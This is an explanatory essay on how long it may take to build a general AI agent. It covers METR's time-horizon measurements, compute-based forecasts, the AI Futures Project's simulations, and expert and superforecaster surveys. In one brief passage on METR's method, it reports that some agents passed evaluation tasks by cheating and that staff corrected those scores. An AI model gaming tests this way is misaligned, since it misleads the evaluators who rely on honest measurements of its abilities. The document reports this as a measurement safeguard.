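# How Long It Takes to Build a General AI Agent, and What Determines It

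## What would a general agent be, and what does "how long" measure?

A general AI agent is an AI system that can plan and finish, without supervision, nearly any intellectual job a skilled professional can do. Given only a loose instruction, it would do the work of a tax lawyer or a chip designer, finding out what the task requires and correcting its own errors. As of early December 2026, no public system can do this. Several large companies are trying to build one, and the time they need is also the time that governments and safety researchers have to prepare.

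A chatbot answers a question, then waits while a person decides what to do next. A narrow agent acts by itself, but only within one line of work. A coding agent, for example, can read a company's software, change it, run the tests and try again when they fail, but the company still needs people to negotiate its contracts and decide what to sell. A general agent would cover as many subjects as a chatbot and act as independently as a coding agent.

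Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older name for roughly this idea, but it is a poor unit of measurement because its definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists eight. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". Another compares an AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and on that measure OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. A third, "transformative AI", is based on a system's effects rather than its abilities, and requires it to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

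The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

### Three milestones on the way

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Three of them are steps toward a general agent.

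The earliest is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more technical version in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires the AI to keep coding going as fast as human coders would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power. Somebody still has to decide what to code. Forecasters call this missing skill research taste, the ability to set research directions, pick the experiments worth running and draw the right lesson from the results.

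A Superhuman AI Researcher has that skill too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This description doesn't cover other professions, so a system could be unmatched at improving language models but mediocre at reading X-rays.

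Top-Expert-Dominating AI closes most of that gap because it is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power. The milestone doesn't require physical work or actual deployment in offices. It is the milestone closest to a general agent, but it is somewhat more demanding, because a general agent only has to match a skilled professional, not the best in the field.

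The definitions of the milestones determine their order, but not the time between them. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to do the coding, and an AI that beats experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research. In the group's December 2025 simulations, progress after the Superhuman AI Researcher ranged from a burst lasting months to a stall that only more computing power could end. The group also admits that its step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is "very rough", which is a serious weakness for estimating when a general agent will arrive.

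### Three questions in one

"How long until a general agent?" can mean "On what date will the first one exist anywhere?" The answer depends on technology, but also on chip supplies, laws, wars and whether companies choose to slow down.

"How long" can also mean how many months a team would need with a stated budget, a stated number of staff and computers, and today's published knowledge. The answer depends on those conditions, and it is the one a funder or a minister can use, because they partly choose the resources. Published forecasts often mix the two questions. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the leading companies stopped for a year, the date would slip by about a year, but the amount of work left would stay the same.

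The question can also be about wide use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

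### How a company builds a model

Every current agent is built around a model, a very large neural network. A company produces the model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Further training rewards it for completing tasks correctly. The computation used to produce a model is called its training compute.

Before an expensive training run, researchers use smaller runs to test ideas, such as changes to the network's design, the mix of data or the way training rewards success. These ideas are algorithms in a broad sense, and the computation used to test them is called experiment compute. Improving algorithms therefore requires enough chips to test ideas, as well as good ideas.

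The finished model can only produce output. To make an agent, engineers connect it to ordinary software that passes the model a goal, lets it run commands or open files, feeds back the results, and repeats these steps until the job is finished or abandoned. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this software a scaffold.

Better models come from more computation and from better use of it. Forecasters combine the two in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sometimes calls algorithmic improvements "compute multipliers". If a company triples its training compute and finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result, its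 effective compute rises sixfold.

Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. If hardware and algorithms each supply half of the growth in effective compute, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow only 1.5 times as fast, since the hardware half has not changed. Doubling the growth rate through algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress to go three times as fast.

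Effective compute, however, cannot be measured directly. A method is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the compute, and deciding what counts as the same result requires a measure of ability.

### Measuring ability in human working time

For agents the usual measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One was a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, another a 56-minute job of converting data between formats, another an eight-hour effort to speed up a trading program. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, and AI agents then tried the same tasks about eight times each.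 For each agent the researchers fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 model in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

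An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and the agent may still fail at some shorter tasks. Most employers would require a higher success rate, and horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

The number also depends on the kind of work and on who is timed doing it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) stresses that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers did. An agent that can do a task that takes a contractor a day may therefore be doing what a maintainer could do in an hour or two.

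Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between two and thirty minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What agents can do in late 2026

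*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents new measurements that METR published on November 20, 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Individual estimates at this range are very uncertain because very long tasks are scarce and researchers often have to guess how long a person would need for them. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

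Agents do worst on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgments of research taste and much professional work are similarly hard to check automatically.

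Figures from inside the companies are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer OpenAI data showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

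Some critics think such numbers discredit the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons inferred from benchmark scores, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is real, and it is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a description of office life. But part of it may come from how task length was measured. If the companies' staff judged length by their own speed on code they knew well, the difference in speed between maintainers and contractors could account for much of the ratio. It would not account for all of it, and Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

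### Distance divided by pace

The time needed to build a general agent is the remaining progress divided by the pace of progress. Remaining progress can be measured in years of progress at an earlier reference pace, such as the pace before AI did much of the research. The AI Futures Project used a similar method for its *AI 2027* forecast, estimating how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed them up.

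Suppose four years of work remain at the old pace. If progress now runs steadily at double that pace, the work takes two years.

Suppose instead that the pace starts at the old rate and doubles every year. Because the pace keeps changing, we have to add up the progress made at each moment. After *T* years, the total is (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2 years of old-pace work. Setting this equal to 4 gives 2^*T* ≈ 3.77, and *T* ≈ 1.9 years. The first calendar year covers about 1.4 years of old-pace work, and the remaining 2.6 take another eleven months.

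The two cases take almost the same time here only because the remaining work would take four years at the old pace. Whether progress is accelerating matters most to people who think the goal is far away. If the remaining work would take eight years at the old pace, it would take four years at a steady double pace and 2.7 at the accelerating one. If it would take one year, the steady pace would be faster, at six months compared with nine.

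Money, staff, computing power and AI assistance all affect the pace, while a missing idea would add to the distance. Nobody knows either quantity well. The best outside evidence on the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That range alone means that a distance of four years at the historical rate could take anywhere from 16 months to just over three years.

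The distance is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly what a general agent requires. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered an estimate of the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had been so impressive. At Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of four months, this revision brought the milestone about six months closer. If a general agent is two to eight years of work away at the old pace, and the pace is now 1.3 to 3 times as fast, the time required ranges from eight months to just over six years.

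## How do models turn measured progress into a date?

Forecasters usually choose a quantity that has been rising steadily, decide what level a general AI agent would require, and work out when the trend will reach it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra chose computing power. Since 2025 many forecasts have used METR's time horizon instead, and the AI Futures Project feeds several measures into a simulation in which AI speeds up its own development. Most of the disagreement is about what level is required and whether past growth rates will hold.

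### Computing power

In the 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could first afford to train a transformative AI. The estimate starts with the training requirement, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train such a system with the algorithms of the time. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second and takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to become a fully trained adult, which makes 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past may have performed about 10^41. Cotra put most weight on estimates between these two. Several of them assume a neural network about as big as a brain and differ in how much training it needs.

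The other inputs are the price of computation and the amount somebody would be willing to spend on one training run. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed each year. The system becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ training requirement

with algorithmic efficiency set to 1 in 2020. Cotra's median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra brought it forward to about 2040.

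Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later compared Cotra's inputs with what happened. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, and it grew 200%. The low figure came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, about progress in matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network.

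An error like that compounds. Algorithms that improve by 30% a year become 3.7 times as efficient in five years, while at 200% a year they become 243 times as efficient. Suppose spending grows 50% a year and each dollar buys 30% more computation every year. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, and a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, compared with 16 months at the faster rate.

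The training requirement is a bigger problem, because the biological comparisons span 17 powers of ten. Experience has ruled out little except the very bottom of the range. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did not transform the world, though outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the figure for a human upbringing.

Cotra's calculation also leaves out how AI could speed up its own progress before it reaches the threshold. A system that could do a fifth of office work would attract investment and could help design chips and algorithms. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this effect in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measures the time between AI that could do 20% of intellectual tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second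 would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

At the growth rates in the example above, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years with slow algorithmic progress and just over five with fast. Davidson's median was about three years, because automation raises the growth rates over time. The 10,000-fold figure is a judgment, though, and if the true figure were 100, the increase would take half as long at any steady growth rate. The 20% starting point is also hard to identify, because there is no agreed list of intellectual tasks.

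### Extending the time-horizon trend

Time horizons avoid the guess about training requirements because they measure what AI systems can do, whatever went into them. A forecaster needs the current horizon *h*, a target horizon *H* and a doubling time *d*:

time needed = *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models, gives some details of how METR measures *h*. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average. Staff look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, and correct those scores before calculating the horizon. The process takes at least a week or two for each AI.

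The doubling time *d* depends on which years are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. According to Faisal, the November 2026 update puts it at about 3.6 months, which is about half the seven months of the original trend.

Part of the change comes from the tasks. With the larger set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the larger set. Fithian found that among tasks that take two to thirty minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for an AI, which may also have made progress after GPT-4 look faster than it was.

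That easy stretch can't explain the progress since then. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a working week by autumn 2026 takes a little over five doublings in about twenty months, or about one every four months.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best models had just reached that limit, an example target of 2,000 hours, about one working year, would be 125 times as long. That is about seven doublings, since 2^7 is 128. Seven doublings would take about two years at three and a half months each, ending in mid-2028, or about four years at seven months each, ending in mid-2030.

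Going from the November figure of a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours requires a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at the current rate, which gives the summer of 2028, or 40 months at the old rate, which gives early 2030. These dates have hardly changed since the spring.

Errors in the measured horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the times people took to complete tasks. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, equivalent to at most two months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler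 couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

### What the trend leaves out

The required success rate matters more. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is nearly two and a half doublings, so an employer who wants 80% success would wait another nine months at the current rate.

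METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short. But GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons lie on the same fitted curve, so we can extend it to estimate the 99% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds of success by 1.39, and going from 50% to 99% raises them by 4.60, which is 3.3 times as much. The 99% horizon is therefore about eight halvings below the 50% horizon, or roughly half a minute. At the current rate, eight doublings take nearly two and a half years. A curve extended this far is only a rough guide, but a patient or client might well demand 99% success, which would move the working-year date in the example from 2028 to the end of 2030.

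A general agent must also do jobs very different from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings, or one year at the current rate. If horizons in the hardest professions are a thousandth of those in software, they will reach any given length about three years after software does.

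This assumes that AI improves equally fast in every field, which Naam argues is not true of real work. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents can do tasks of only about 12 minutes in the company's own research with 80% success. That task length also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. A lower starting point delays the date by a fixed amount, but slower growth delays it more the further away the target is. Four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, but if further data confirmed the slower growth, it would be the most damaging objection to the method.

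The test's ceiling also causes problems, because once an agent passes nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under three hours to just over twelve. Newsroom America reports that the November update adds much longer tasks. These are still slow and expensive to time, because a month-long task means paying several people to spend a month each on it.

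A working year is also a convenient target, and nobody has shown that a system that reaches it is a general agent. The horizon an agent needs depends on how its work can be divided. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In METR's long tasks, each step depends on earlier ones, as when fixing one fault in a program reveals another. It is unclear how much professional work is like that. If most of it can be split into day-long pieces, a horizon of a few weeks with high reliability might be enough.

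Finally, the trend might change. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. The data so far show no sign of a slowdown. But small changes in growth can greatly alter a long extrapolation, and people who expect AI to help with its own development have reason to think the doubling time will keep shrinking.

### A simulation with feedback

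The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, follows a leading AI company through three stages. First, AI gradually takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Next, it catches up with people in research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. Finally, AI runs the research and advances to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and beyond.

Each simulation starts from projections of the company's computing power and human staff. The model combines coding labour from people and AI agents. More coding labour allows more experiments, within the limits of experiment compute, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. Lifland and Kokotajlo both assume that a top researcher learns about four times as much from the same experiments as an average one. What the company learns makes its algorithms more efficient, which raises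 effective compute. AI can then take over more of the coding and more of the choice of experiments, and the loop repeats with a stronger AI.

Because nobody knows the inputs precisely, each author gives a range for every input, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. Lifland and Kokotajlo can therefore use the same equations and still get forecasts two years apart.

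The amount of effective compute an Automated Coder would require matters more than most inputs. The forecasters first estimated it by guessing what time horizon such a system would need and how fast horizons rise with effective compute. By August 2026 they had become unhappy with this method, because they weren't sure which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and because disagreements about the shape of the curve led to vastly different dates.

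So they added two other methods. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks the excess over 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

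The starting value is the weakest part of the calculation. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. With that value, the excess over 1 starts at 0.04 and must double nearly nine times, which moves the date to the spring of 2030. Much of the evidence for a higher value comes from engineers' own impressions.

The other method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points that models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and models were gaining about 15 points a year. The authors extended that trend to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so they gave this method less weight.

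The August version also included the step of training a new model before the company can benefit from a better algorithm. Earlier simulations had let the company benefit at once. The change made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025. While the group was writing it, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander, one of them, suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

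The December 2025 model gave later dates, with a median for an Automated Coder of late 2029 from Kokotajlo and early 2032 from Lifland. The dates were later mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. That weakened the early feedback, which has the longest time to build up.

Three months later, in April 2026, the AI Futures Project reversed much of the change. It moved Kokotajlo's median to the middle of 2028 and Lifland's to the middle of 2030, and brought its forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI forward by about a year and a half. METR's larger task set and three new models had shown faster growth in the time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Outside the benchmarks, Anthropic's coding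 agent, Claude Code, had reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting even earlier dates.

In August 2026 the group introduced new methods, but its forecasts became only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo took comfort that time horizons, uplift and revenue all pointed to about the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The group also judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo now gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and no other author expected it sooner. The group said its dates assume companies go as fast as is technically possible.

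The November update, less than three months later, was the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the August simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

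These dates are for different milestones, so they shouldn't be read as a single downward trend. The November change is bigger than it looks, because the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is earlier than the date it gave in April for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

### Several methods, one November

A model whose predictions have just turned out wrong is a poor basis for a new forecast, and the forecasters also tried simpler methods, each of which extends a single trend or a small set of equations. The table gives the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

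| Method | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI has the necessary taste | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
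| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread of about 16 months, which is narrow for a forecast of something nobody has built.

The methods are not independent, which makes their agreement less convincing. Several of them start from METR's assessment of Anthropic, figures that Anthropic published, or its employees' reports of how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's employees overestimate that help, more than one date moves later. Replacing the employees' reports with the assumption that there was no meaningful automation a year ago shifts the index-based method's date by five months. The methods based on labour uplift and automation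 levels, however, leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates would be too late if this effect is strong.

The filtered model gives the earliest date, and it deserves the most suspicion. Filtering means running the old simulations, throwing away those that don't match the new evidence, and taking the median of the rest. This is a sound way to learn which inputs were wrong if the equations are right. Here fewer than 4% of even the most aggressive simulations had reached the observed speed-up, so the February date comes from a small minority of unusually fast simulations. A search for reasons why the model had failed reached no strong conclusion. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, moved the date later, because most of the surviving simulations had been growing even faster than that.

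The survivors also imply that, in the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But in tests METR published in November, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research are more favorable, putting Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. When researchers disagree about which direction to pursue, it may take months to find out who was right. Whether taste on checkable tasks carries over to these choices could decide between the early dates in the table and much later ones.

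The date for a general agent is even more uncertain. Most of the simple methods stop at the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the later forecasts use the full model, the only one in which the pace changes as AI takes over the research. The 35–65% range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 therefore depends on the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could be wrong by a year or more, and on the group's rough assumption about how quickly skill in research becomes skill in everything else. If that transfer is slow, an AI could outdo every machine-learning researcher in 2027 while employers still need people for much of their other work.

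## What do experts and forecasting panels expect, and how good is their record?

Most published dates for a general agent come from asking a group of informed people when they expect one and combining their answers, rather than from a simulation. These dates range from 2028 to 2116, and most are later than the AI Futures Project's. But many of the people who give late dates have also underestimated AI on recent short-term questions, so their record matters as much as their median forecasts.

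### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked about "full automation of labour", meaning that somebody could build a machine to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The medians were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence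 and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Part of the 69-year gap probably comes from what respondents did just before they answered. Before answering the second question, respondents had to estimate when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. There was also a gap in 2016, when the two dates were 45 and 122 years away.

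Turning the answers into a median also takes some judgement. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If they average the curves, sceptics have a large effect. For example, if 40% of respondents give almost no chance this century, the other 60% must reach an average of 83% before the combined probability reaches one half.

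Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part in Grace and colleagues' *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A reader objected in a comment on the paper that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which reduces this concern but doesn't show what the people who didn't respond think.

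AI Impacts repeated the survey with 1,580 researchers in late 2024. The title of its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought". Even those answers are two years old.

### Panels and prediction platforms

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. It also surveys the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when AGI will arrive, under an unusually exact definition. The AI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional,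 by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

These medians leave out the 20% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, so the experts' overall median date is about 2057.

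A general agent could arrive some years before the panel's AGI, because the panel's AGI must meet a higher standard and be on sale. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

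Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Its AGI question has nearly 2,000 responses, which in February 2026 averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. But the question fits a general agent badly, because one of its four conditions requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which is irrelevant to office work, and none tests whether an AI can complete a project lasting several weeks.

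Sentinel, a forecasting group, has changed its forecast the most in recent months. According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in November 2026 it moved its expected date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### Company leaders

The heads of the leading AI companies give the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that some of these executives expected AGI within one to four years.

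Experts' forecasts are often too vague to score. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He later wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Critics say he keeps pushing the date back. Defenders answer that talking like an educated person and doing original science are different abilities. That is fair, but it also makes it hard to hold him to either forecast.

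Investors reward predictions that general AI agents will arrive soon, so leaders of AI companies have a motive to exaggerate. But they also see unreleased models and know next year's budgets. We can best judge their forecasts by how far off their earlier ones were.

### Why the dates differ

The table compares these forecasts. It includes AI Digest's survey of 421 people, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the 2019 researcher survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

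| Who | What they were dating | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, compared with the median paid worker | 2019 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |
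| AI Digest respondents | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Around the start of 2025 | 2030 |
| Company leaders | Human-level AI, loosely defined | 2025 | 2026–2029 (range) |
| Metaculus users | Four conditions, including robotics | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Expert panel | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
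| Superforecasters | The same as the expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 |

The largest gap is between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues note that even with the definition fixed, framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, it matters whether people are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or for the chance for a given year.

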